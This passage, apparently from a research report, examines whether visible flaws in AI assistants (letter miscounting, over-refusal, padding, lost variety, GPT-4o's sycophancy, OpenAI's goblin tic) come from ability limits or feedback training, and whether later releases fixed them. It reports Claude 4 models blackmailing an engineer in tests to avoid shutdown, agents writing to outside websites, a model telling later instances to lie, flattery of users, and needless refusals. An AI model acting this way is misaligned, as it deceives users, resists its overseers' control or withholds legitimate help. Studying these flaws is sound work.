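3. Do some of its answers to the same prompt avoid the error? If so, training has something better to reward.
4. Does a plain instruction remove the error? If so, the error is a habit that the model is able to drop.
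5. Does the error shrink in a more capable model that received similar feedback? If so, ability was probably the obstacle.

These comparisons can mislead because a base model only continues text, and its behaviour depends heavily on how that text begins. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, had the Llama 3.1 8B base model complete the sentence "Here is a metaphor about time: time is ...". It compared time to many different things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same words, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river.

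A model that admits a mistake may only be agreeing with the person who pointed it out. To rule this out, a tester has to also challenge correct answers and see whether the model defends them. Even if the model does recognize the mistake, it may not have been able to write a correct answer, since checking an answer is often easier than producing one.

Sampling several answers can make guesswork look like ability. If the correct answer is always one, two or three, a model that picks one of these at random has a 98% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. A small sample can also miss rare good answers that long training could make common.

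An instruction may supply a method that the model lacked. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) describes a workaround for counting the r's in "strawberry", in which the user asks the model to list the letters in order and then count the r's in its list. ChatGPT gets the right answer this way, but the user has done part of the work by breaking up the task.

Comparisons between weaker and stronger models are hard to interpret because developers rarely change ability alone. A new model is usually also trained on new feedback, which sometimes includes the previous model's embarrassing failures. Some limits of ability also shrink very slowly. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count the items in a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between. The typical model lost count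 after about 50 items, and the best after 627. The median limit rose only 1.6-fold across successive years of releases, while the amount of text that models could take in grew about 80-fold. Across 77 models that could answer with or without reasoning first, reasoning produced a median change of zero and used 224 times as many tokens.

A person with a pencil doesn't have this limit, so a rater would find the error absurd. There is no evidence that raters rewarded it, and its persistence in better models doesn't show that feedback training caused it.

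### Why models miscount letters

The usual explanation is tokenization, which splits text into pieces called tokens before a model receives it. "Strawberry" may arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry", each represented by a number. To count the r's, the model must have learned that "str" contains one and "berry" contains two. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) argues that even a model that counts perfectly would fail if it did not know the letters in one of the tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 15.25% of letter counts wrong in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025).

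Other evidence suggests that tokenization is only part of the problem. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found that most errors involved letters that appear more than once in a word, and concluded that the main difficulty was the counting itself. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on words of four to ten letters. The number of tokens in a word barely correlated with whether a model counted a letter correctly (−0.05). Word length had a stronger correlation (−0.21), and the number of times the letter appeared had the strongest (−0.31). *SubTokenTest* (2026) reports that models built to work without tokens still struggle with such tasks.

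The best recent evidence that tokenization contributes to these errors comes from Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*. They gave eight open-weight models English words and random strings of the same lengths. Random strings break into shorter tokens, which should make the letters easier to identify. Across all tasks, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a significant difference, and in 23 of those the models did better on the random strings. When models had to give the length of an English word without reasoning first, accuracy fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. But words with more tokens are also longer, so that drop exaggerates the effect of tokenization. Tokenization probably makes letters harder to identify to some extent, but models also have a separate weakness in counting, which appears even when every item is identical.

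Models already made this error before feedback training. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their assistant versions on 10,000 counting questions whose answers were one, two or three. The base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and most of the assistants scored around 40%. Yet a simple classifier that read the models' internal states could recover the right count with over 80% accuracy at most stages of processing. The last stages then pushed several models towards a stock answer, usually "1".

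This result is hard to fit into a simple division between ability and training. The models had the information but did not use it, and their training as assistants did not teach them to. However, Datta and colleagues made the models answer immediately, without first spelling out the word, and used models of at most 9 billion parameters.

Larger models did no better in that experiment. But Larni and colleagues, who asked for the length of a string rather than the count of one letter, found that accuracy rose with size within the Qwen3.5 family, from 70% at 2 billion parameters to 88% at 9 billion and 96% at 27 billion.

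Leading models have improved unevenly. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its chat version reliably counted the r's in "strawberry" but often counted three b's in "blueberry". Most other leading models got "blueberry" right in repeated trials, including some that answered without reasoning first, so tokenization does not make the task impossible. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could finally count the r's in "strawberry". According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ... test* (2026), GPT-5.5 did so correctly but found only two r's in "cranberry", which has three.

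TechRadar suspects that developers fixed letter counting for specific words. A single failed question is weak evidence for this, though such a fix would resemble the way developers block known jailbreaks. In June, *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reported that Google's AI Overviews still found p's in "Google" and that ChatGPT miscounted the n's in the days of the week. Both reports predate the strongest models of late 2026.

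GPT-5.5 admitted its error when TechRadar questioned it. Earlier models could keep repeating an error when challenged. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* quotes a 2024 exchange in which the user spelled out the word and counted three r's, but the chatbot treated this as a clever trick and still answered two.

### The tests applied to four flaws

There is much less evidence on ignored formatting instructions. Larni and colleagues told models to return each answer in a fixed data format. With four examples in the prompt, the five models that reasoned first gave a usable answer between 96.4% and 100% of the time. These rates are slightly too high because the scoring program accepted answers that one model had wrapped in bold type. Dai and Fan noticed that models began to break the required single-number format at the lengths where their counts had become wild guesses. Models may therefore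 ignore some instructions because the task is too hard.

For over-refusal and padding, the first row of the table compares a model with its version from just before the relevant training. That earlier version was not always a base model.

| Test | Miscounted letters | Ignored formatting instructions | Over-refusal | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error present before training | Yes, with scores near chance | No evidence | Rarely: 4% of one harmless set, 71% after safety training | Less: answers grew longer during training |
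| Model recognises it when shown | Sometimes | No evidence | No evidence | Other models do when told to look |
| Some answers avoid it | Yes | Most do on a simple format, but nobody resampled the failures | No evidence | No evidence |
| Plain instruction removes it | Often, if the model spells the word first | Does not apply, since the flaw is ignoring one | Partly, with some loss of safety | No evidence |
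| Shrinks with ability | Usually | No evidence | Unclear, because training changed too | Weak hint: smaller models relied more on length |

Miscounting letters is the flaw most like a limit of ability, because models do it before feedback training and larger models usually do it less. Over-refusal and padding mostly appear during feedback training, so they are better evidence of what feedback does. The empty cells in the table are a weakness, but researchers could fill several of them with little effort, for example by sampling 50 answers to each harmless prompt that a model has refused.

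### Christiano's prediction

In 2023 Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, replied to a critique that called the method disappointing because models were often unhelpful, untruthful and inconsistent. Christiano wrote that these problems came mostly from models "failing to correctly predict which responses a human would rate highly", and that they were fading quickly as models became more capable. Christiano still thought RLHF was plainly inadequate for very powerful models, because it could not effectively constrain a model that only pretended to share its developers' aims, and because people would eventually be unable to understand the consequences of what a model proposed.

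This is close to the verification claim but adds an explanation for early visible faults. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, which the critique cited, partly agreed. It predicted, without much confidence, that better engineering and more capable systems would remove one of the problems it considered most severe.

Letter counting fits Christiano's account fairly well, because raters want the right number and stronger models give it more often. Jailbreaks fit it badly, since the AI Security Institute found that more capable models were hardly any better at resisting them. Over-refusal is harder to judge. Current models refuse few of the older harmless test prompts, but their developers also added borderline examples and changed what they rewarded, so greater capability may not be the only cause.

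A model that gets better at predicting high ratings will drop the faults that raters dislike, but it will also get better at producing whatever they wrongly reward. If the evaluator gives extra points for length, a more capable model should learn to pad more skilfully. Christiano's reply did not mention padding, so this does not make its claim wrong, but the claim can't be extended to every visible flaw.

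Christiano also questioned whether one of the critique's examples, a loss of variety in models' answers, was a problem. Later researchers have studied this loss in much more detail.

### Less varied answers

A rater who sees one pair of answers at a time can't easily detect a lack of variety, or a habit of making lists, and has even more trouble correcting it. If both answers to a request for a metaphor compare time to a river, the rater may notice the resemblance but still has to choose one, so the preferred answer will use the river metaphor either way.

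Training can also remove variety that raters never objected to, because it amplifies mild preferences. According to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), an ideally trained model would use one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even when people have no strong preference between them.

An early report blamed RLHF for a flaw in a model that had not been trained with it. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), first titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave much more confident and uniform answers than its base model. The post was soon corrected and its title shortened, because OpenAI had used a slightly different method with the same human feedback data, training the model to imitate good examples, including its own most highly rated answers. A follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause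 mode-collapse*, found the effect stronger in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF, some of which gave more varied answers than base models.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent work, collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. It scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word.

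Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the study had no suitable baseline. The study compared these scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which have little in common. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20–32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains after this correction. Nobody had collected human answers to the same requests, so it is impossible to say how unusual the models are.

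Of 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5% used a river. This is the most famous example of models giving similar answers, but time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so the example makes the models look more alike than they were on most of the other topics.

Neither study compared models before and after training. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared the base and assistant versions of Qwen3-14B by asking both 200 questions, ten times each, and grouping answers that shared enough wording. The base model's answers formed 9.26 groups per question on average, and the assistant's formed 3.58. The paper concludes that training as an assistant caused the loss, but grouping by wording treats two phrasings of one idea as different. Some of the lost variety may also have come from poor answers. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*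 (2025), the base version of Llama-3-8B gave answers about three times as varied as the assistant's, but the assistant's scored about six times as high for quality.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open Olmo 3 models through each stage of post-training to find where their answers lose variety. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 kinds of task and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the share of the base model's variety that remained.

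| Olmo 3 version | After imitation | After training on preferences | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Chat model | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Stage skipped | Stage skipped | 93% |

Imitation reduced variety the most in both full versions, especially in the reasoning model, whose examples came from only two other models. Training on preferences substantially reduced the chat model's variety further. Removing wrong answers explains part of the loss, but how much varies by task. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 38% of the loss in one programming test and 83% in a test of following instructions. Both full versions lost 63% of their variety in creative writing, although an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

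Fortier and colleagues also found strong similarity straight after imitation, with only modest increases later. They argue that the preferences already exist in the base model and that imitation brings them out. To test this, they trained a base model on about 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors about other topics. The model settled on a favourite comparison for four of the five topics tested. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model still chose a river 48% of the time. With five to seven copies, the model adopted the sandwich comparison, so imitation can introduce a new habit if the examples repeat it enough. The experiment used a small dataset and only metaphors, but it makes it harder to treat a simple before-and-after difference as proof that feedback created the flaw.

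Researchers disagree about whether users can recover the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how the model generates its answers is not enough, but they tested only switching off its reasoning, and there is no obvious reason that would help. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different prompts reliably produced more varied answers. At least some of the sameness is therefore a default that users can change with an instruction, if they know to ask.

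## Developers' own accounts of visible flaws they released

Outside researchers usually have to infer how a commercial assistant acquired a flaw, because they cannot see its reward signals or the discussions before its release. The developer can see both, and occasionally publishes what it found. OpenAI has written in some detail about why a version of GPT-4o flattered its users and why a series of later models kept mentioning goblins.

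### Flattery in GPT-4o

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and completed the release the next day. Users immediately complained that the chatbot praised everything. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

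The fullest explanation is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). For each major update, the company tests many small changes separately and then combines them in one model. The sycophantic update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to how OpenAI used feedback, to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and to how recent its data was.

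The change to feedback added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' clicks can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably also made the model more sycophantic. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

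An example with invented numbers shows how changes that each pass on their own can cause a failure when combined. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 less than a plain one. Ideal training at strength 5 then reduces flattering answers from 50% of the total to 27%. If one change adds 0.1 to the score of a flattering answer, the share after training is 38%, still a minority. With three such changes, a flattering answer scores 0.1 more than a plain one, and the share is 62%.

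OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish the weights of the reward signals or report retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much that signal contributed. The other accounts also point to user feedback as a cause. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who examined the model afterwards concluded they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

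### The decision to launch

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions, had experts use it, tested its safety, and ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users trying the new version with those of everyone else. The safety tests could block a launch but dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI's written rules for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but no release test measured it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

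The fixed tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' reactions and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The newspaper reported a stronger warning. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Four said users in the A/B test preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. By contrast, OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. But if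 the employees are right, some staff had more than a feeling of unease before the launch and had identified the flaw by name.

The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, that the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the experts. That mistake explains the launch, but not why the A/B results were good.

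The users may really have liked being flattered. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises three experiments with 2,405 participants that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science*. Advice that took the participants' side made them surer that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel, yet they preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it. If ChatGPT's users were similar, a larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong decision, because the test measured whether people liked the model.

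The third of the six conditions for removing a visible flaw was not met, because users did not mark the flattery down, whether they overlooked it or enjoyed it. The sixth was not met either, because the developer gave the flattery too little weight against users' approval, both when setting the rewards and when deciding to launch. The second condition, that somebody notices the flaw, was partly met. The experts noticed something, but their managers overruled them.

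This is a problem for the strict, single-run reading of the verification claim, because people could see the flaw in the answers about cereal cafes without a better way of checking them. The training did give users what they had rewarded, as a defender could point out, but OpenAI had written that it did not want this behaviour, and its main reward signal had previously restrained the behaviour.

The case better fits the reading that covers a series of releases, because OpenAI recognised the fault within three days and withdrew the model. OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced behavior", but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, from late March, was sycophantic too, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI left this milder form of the flaw in the product after everyone knew about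 it, because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour, including personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company went beyond release tests for sycophancy by scoring the new model's answers for it and using the score as a reward during training.

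### The goblins

The second flaw took far longer to explain than the first. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, traces its models' habit of putting goblins, gremlins and similar creatures into metaphors.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI first measured how often ChatGPT used the word "goblin". Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked them to include the word. Its use had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find this especially alarming. With GPT-5.4, in March 2026, the numbers rose further, and some users complained that the word came up in "almost every conversation", as Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports.

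This time the investigators looked at which responses mentioned goblins. Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. It averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Nerdy was instructed to use playful language, which accounts for some of the difference but doesn't explain why mentions kept increasing from one model to the next.

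The investigators compared answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

That figure is the share of datasets in which answers with the creatures scored higher, and OpenAI does not say how much higher. The answers were also not matched pairs. An answer with a goblin may have been more playful throughout, and the higher scores could have been due to the playfulness. This makes little difference to the trained model, because training also spreads features that merely accompany high scores.

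OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as training went on, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without those instructions. For example, if mentions tripled from one answer in 100 to three in 100 with the instructions, they might also triple from one in 10,000 to three in 10,000 without them. OpenAI concludes that the style carried over from one setting to the other. This is the most likely explanation, although the company reports no training run without the Nerdy reward, which would have ruled out some other cause acting on both.

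Reusing the model's own writing probably spread the habit further. Developers often train models to imitate answers that a model produced during reinforcement learning. If some of those answers mention goblins, the next round of training starts from a model that already tends to mention them. The habit can then outlast the reward that created it, because a score that neither rewards nor penalizes goblins does nothing to remove them.

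GPT-5.5 seems to be an example. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had retired Nerdy by then, and it removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Investigators found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples the model had learned to imitate. They also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

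As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The instruction, which Gizmodo quotes, appeared twice and told GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins or similar creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who liked the goblins.

### Whether anyone could have marked the goblins down

A rater would have had no good reason to reject an answer for containing one "little goblin". OpenAI calls a single instance harmless or even charming. Like the habit of making lists, the fault was visible only across many answers.

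Suppose that one answer in 10,000 mentions a goblin, and that this rises by 175%, to 2.75 in 10,000. Someone who reads 2,000 answers has an 18% chance of seeing a goblin mentioned before the rise and a 42% chance after it, and would not find either outcome unusual. A program that searched a million answers would find about 100 mentions before the rise and 275 after it. The starting rate is invented, but the same contrast would hold for any rare word.

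Raters comparing answers in the ordinary way therefore could not have met the second and third conditions, that the rater notices the flaw and marks it down. The fourth condition failed too, because a reward intended for a nerdy manner also favoured mentions of creatures. The sixth failed for a while, since OpenAI knew about the rise in November but did not think it worth pursuing until March.

It is unclear whether human feedback was involved. OpenAI writes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards" to these metaphors, but doesn't say who or what did the scoring. Human raters may have chosen the more playful answers, and a reward model trained on their choices may have given too much weight to the creatures in them. Or an AI grader may have compared each answer with a written description of the personality and counted goblins as a sign of nerdiness. The second explanation seems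 at least as likely, given how much grading the leading developers now leave to models. Both would count as feedback training, but only the first would be evidence about human raters, so the case can't support any claim about what people overlook or reward.

It does bear on the verification claim in another way. Counting a word is about the easiest check there is, and OpenAI could have run it at any time, but it had to know the word was worth counting. No list of tests drawn up in advance would have included goblins, and the company found them because one researcher happened to have seen a few. For the reading about successive releases, the delay matters more. OpenAI released two more models with the habit after first measuring it, partly because nobody gave it priority and partly because the next model was already in training when the company found the answer.

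### Accounts from other developers

The closest equivalent from another company is Anthropic's account of worse behaviour. In tests with fictional scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, which anyone who read the transcript would object to. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: the company's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour was a side effect of training for other skills, or safety training had left a gap.

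Anthropic attributed the bad behaviour mainly to a gap between training and testing. Nearly all of the relevant training data consisted of ordinary conversations, in which the model only had to reply, whereas in the tests it worked as an agent with tools that let it act. The behaviour became substantially rarer when Anthropic added descriptions of tools to its existing safety exercises, even though the users' requests stayed the same and the model did not need the tools. Further reinforcement learning did not bring the behaviour back, which counts against the other two explanations.

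This was a failure of training coverage, and it caused the reward model to fail too. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of scenarios like those in the tests and trained a model on answers in which it resisted temptation, but bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Using the company's reward model to select the answers worked even less well, probably because that model was poor at identifying good behaviour in such situations. Training on answers in which the assistant also explained its values reduced the rate to about 3%.

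Evan Hubinger is a co-author, and the episode fits his argument about iteration quite well, since the team could recognise blackmail, measure it and try one remedy after another. The team also went well beyond its first remedy, which was to train on correct behaviour in the same kind of scenario.

Anthropic's account is better evidence about causes than either of OpenAI's, because it rests on experiments that changed the training. But the blackmail occurred in tests that researchers designed to provoke it, while ChatGPT's users encountered the flattery and the goblins in ordinary use.

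Other accounts give less detail. In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate images of people, three weeks after launching it. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave two reasons in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The first was a coverage failure, in which Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those for particular historical settings. The second was over-refusal, as the model had become far more cautious than intended and refused some innocent prompts. Raghavan did not describe the training or explain what the tests before launch had found.

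Sometimes a developer acknowledges a flaw without explaining it. In the spring of 2026, hundreds of people reported that Claude kept telling them to go to bed, in one case at 8:30 in the morning. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* that an Anthropic employee had called this "a bit of a character tic" which the company hoped to fix in future models. Outside experts suggested that the cause was phrases in the training data, hidden instructions, or a way of ending long conversations. Any of these could be right. People would have made similar guesses about the goblins if OpenAI had not examined its own rewards.

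Not every visible fault in a released product comes from training. When Anthropic investigated a decline in the quality of Claude Code, its programming tool, it found three separate causes, including a limit on how much the model could write. InfoQ (2026) reports that neither the company's tests nor its employees' own use of the product had caught any of them. These were changes to the product around the model, so they are not evidence about raters, but they show that release checks can miss an obvious decline that feedback training did not cause.

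### How far to trust these reports

A handful of cases is too few to show how often each cause operates, particularly when the companies choose which cases to explain. OpenAI published both of its reports after public complaints, and the one about goblins appeared in the same week that users found the odd instruction in the code for Codex. The published cases leave out flaws that staff fixed quietly, that users never noticed, or that a company would rather not discuss. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The acknowledgment came a day after outside researchers published a report about the episode.

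The companies also choose which details to disclose. Reporters, not OpenAI's two posts, were the source for the most damaging parts of the GPT-4o story, which were that staff had discussed sycophancy by name and that the restored version had the same fault. What OpenAI did disclose is fairly credible, since a company has little reason to invent a story in which it ignored its own experts. Its claims about which rewards caused which flaws deserve more caution, because outsiders lack the data and models needed to check them.

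There may soon be more cases to compare. Later in September, OpenAI published six more reports of misbehaviour and a framework for releasing others faster, whether or not it has explained or fixed the problem (Pearl, 2026, *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'*). The six reports include a made-up citation and a model that told later instances of itself to lie. A reader would have to look up the citation to discover that it was false, so such reports will not necessarily add to the evidence on flaws that anyone can see.

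## Which visible flaws were corrected across releases

The companies' accounts explain how a few flaws arose, but checking whether the fixes lasted requires examining later models. The second reading of the verification claim is that developers who can see a flaw remove it over successive releases. If that is right, the needless refusals, flattery and padding of earlier assistants should have faded by late 2026.

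The main records are system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's tests and behaviour at release. Scores from two cards are rarely comparable, even when the tests have the same name. Anthropic notes that its figures for older models differ from those in earlier cards because it keeps updating its evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a similar warning about changes to policies, graders and datasets. Both companies rerun some older models on the current tests, which allows sound comparisons within a single card. These comparisons usually cover only a handful of models from about the same year.

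### Needless refusals

The comparison covering the longest period uses XSTest, where refusals of safe prompts fell from 38% for Llama 2 in 2023 to under 3% for current models. The two studies scored answers differently, but that is unlikely to explain so large a drop. Over that period, developers changed both their training data and their rewards.

Yet the same models refused far more of the prompts in FalseReject, which appeared two years after XSTest. Developers have largely fixed the refusals that first made the flaw well known, but models still wrongly refuse prompts that developers have had less time to study.

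The best series of results for Claude comes from the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1. Anthropic tested recent models on harmful requests and on harmless but sensitive ones, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It turned off the separate filters used in the released products, so the results describe the models themselves. The table shows each model's error rates with and without the claude.ai system prompt, the standing instructions that the service gives the model.

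| Model (2026 release) | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | With system prompt | Harmful requests assisted, no system prompt | With system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 (June) | 0.59% | 1.54% | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Fable 5 (June) | 0.01% | 0.59% | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Opus 5 (July) | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Fable 5.1 (September) | 0% | 0.34% | 5.33% | 0.47% |

Without a system prompt, over-refusal has almost disappeared on this test, so the test can hardly measure further improvement. The drop from 0.01% to zero isn't meaningful, since Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, scored 0.03%.

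Fable 5.1 refused the fewest harmless requests but also assisted the most harmful ones. Most of the gap between it and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case it declined to name a dose for injection, then gave specific details on making the injection safer. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the answers it marked as harmful discouraged drug use, so the 5.33% overstates the danger. Even so, the two error rates moved in opposite directions, as they would if a developer had reduced one error by accepting more of the other, without making the model much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

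OpenAI's record is harder to trace. On its public evaluations page, OpenAI scored over-refusal as the share of harmless requests that a model complied with. The card for GPT-6 Astra instead plots helpfulness on legitimate requests against safety on harmful ones. Astra did better on both than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and it added fewer unnecessary or judgmental caveats. This is stronger evidence of progress than a fall in refusals alone, because Astra became more helpful without giving more unsafe answers. But the comparison covers only models from 2026, so it doesn't show how Astra compares with GPT-4.

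Refusals have meanwhile become more common in some newer kinds of work. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. Users had met the same flaw earlier, when models refused to explain how to kill a computer process.

Users also encounter safety filters that block harmless messages. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes customers and researchers whose first message set off the safeguards. A month later, OpenAI said its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. It acknowledged that this could hinder harmless users, and let them retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model.

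By September, Anthropic had eased its filters somewhat. To measure the change, it sampled cybersecurity sessions from users of two earlier models and had an AI grader pick out the purely defensive ones, such as patching a known weakness. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these tasks than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The company said it would keep blocking some harmless uses out of caution while it improved the filters.

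Over-refusal has decreased in the models, but some of it has returned through filters in the products built around them. Refusals by a filter don't count against the verification claim, though someone whose harmless question goes unanswered may care little whether the model or a filter refused it.

### Flattery

After public criticism of GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, which Willison notes was only a temporary fix. For GPT-5, released on 7 August, the company included a sycophancy score in the training reward. OpenAI explains that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's answers less than further training does.

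OpenAI tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 for sycophancy on a fixed set of conversations, where lower scores are better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main chat model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In random samples of answers from real use, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5's main chat model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

A model trained to lower a score will usually lower it, so the first set of figures could mean only that GPT-5 had learned to avoid what the scorer penalized. The results from real use are evidence against this, because the improvement there was at least as large as the 64% fall on the fixed test. They would be more convincing if they came from a different scorer, since a single scorer would miss the same things each time. The percentages also don't show how common flattery was to begin with.

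Even with those doubts, a fall of about two-thirds in roughly three months is the fastest well-measured correction of a visible flaw in these records. But by November 2025 users were complaining that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, a different but related fault. Changes after that are hard to track from published figures. The first nine sections of the GPT-6 Astra card cover safety, health, hallucinations, alignment and monitoring, and none of them has a heading on sycophancy. The card may discuss the subject elsewhere, but it has no obvious successor to the GPT-5 figures.

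Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, but its June 2026 card still reports a marked improvement from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, so the earlier releases had not removed the flaw. Anthropic also qualified this result with a remark about "wet blanket" responses. The phrase suggests answers that dampen the user's enthusiasm too much. If so, training against flattery may have produced some of the opposite fault.

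### Length

The evidence on length is mostly descriptive. In November 2026, OpenAI told developers that GPT-6.2 Astra writes more concisely by default and suggested that they revisit prompts telling it to be concise (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*). Developers had used those prompts to reduce padding, and keeping them for a model that is already concise may make its answers too short.

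The guidance is for people who write their own instructions, so the new default probably comes from OpenAI's training rather than a system prompt. This change is the clearest sign in late 2026 that a leading developer has acted on padding. But "more concise" could mean 10% shorter or 50% shorter.

Claude's record is mixed. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 5's answers were longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm, such as harm from drugs. The September card describes a similar problem in Fable 5.1, whose refusals went on to give practical detail, and adds that Anthropic had seen this pattern in past releases. Extra length matters more in these conversations because the added material makes the answer risky.

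Anthropic says testers found that the newest version, Fable 5.2, communicates more clearly than earlier Fable and Mythos models. This is the company's summary of its testers' opinions, and clear answers can still be long. A developer could easily check whether answers have become shorter by giving the same few hundred prompts to each release and publishing the average word count.

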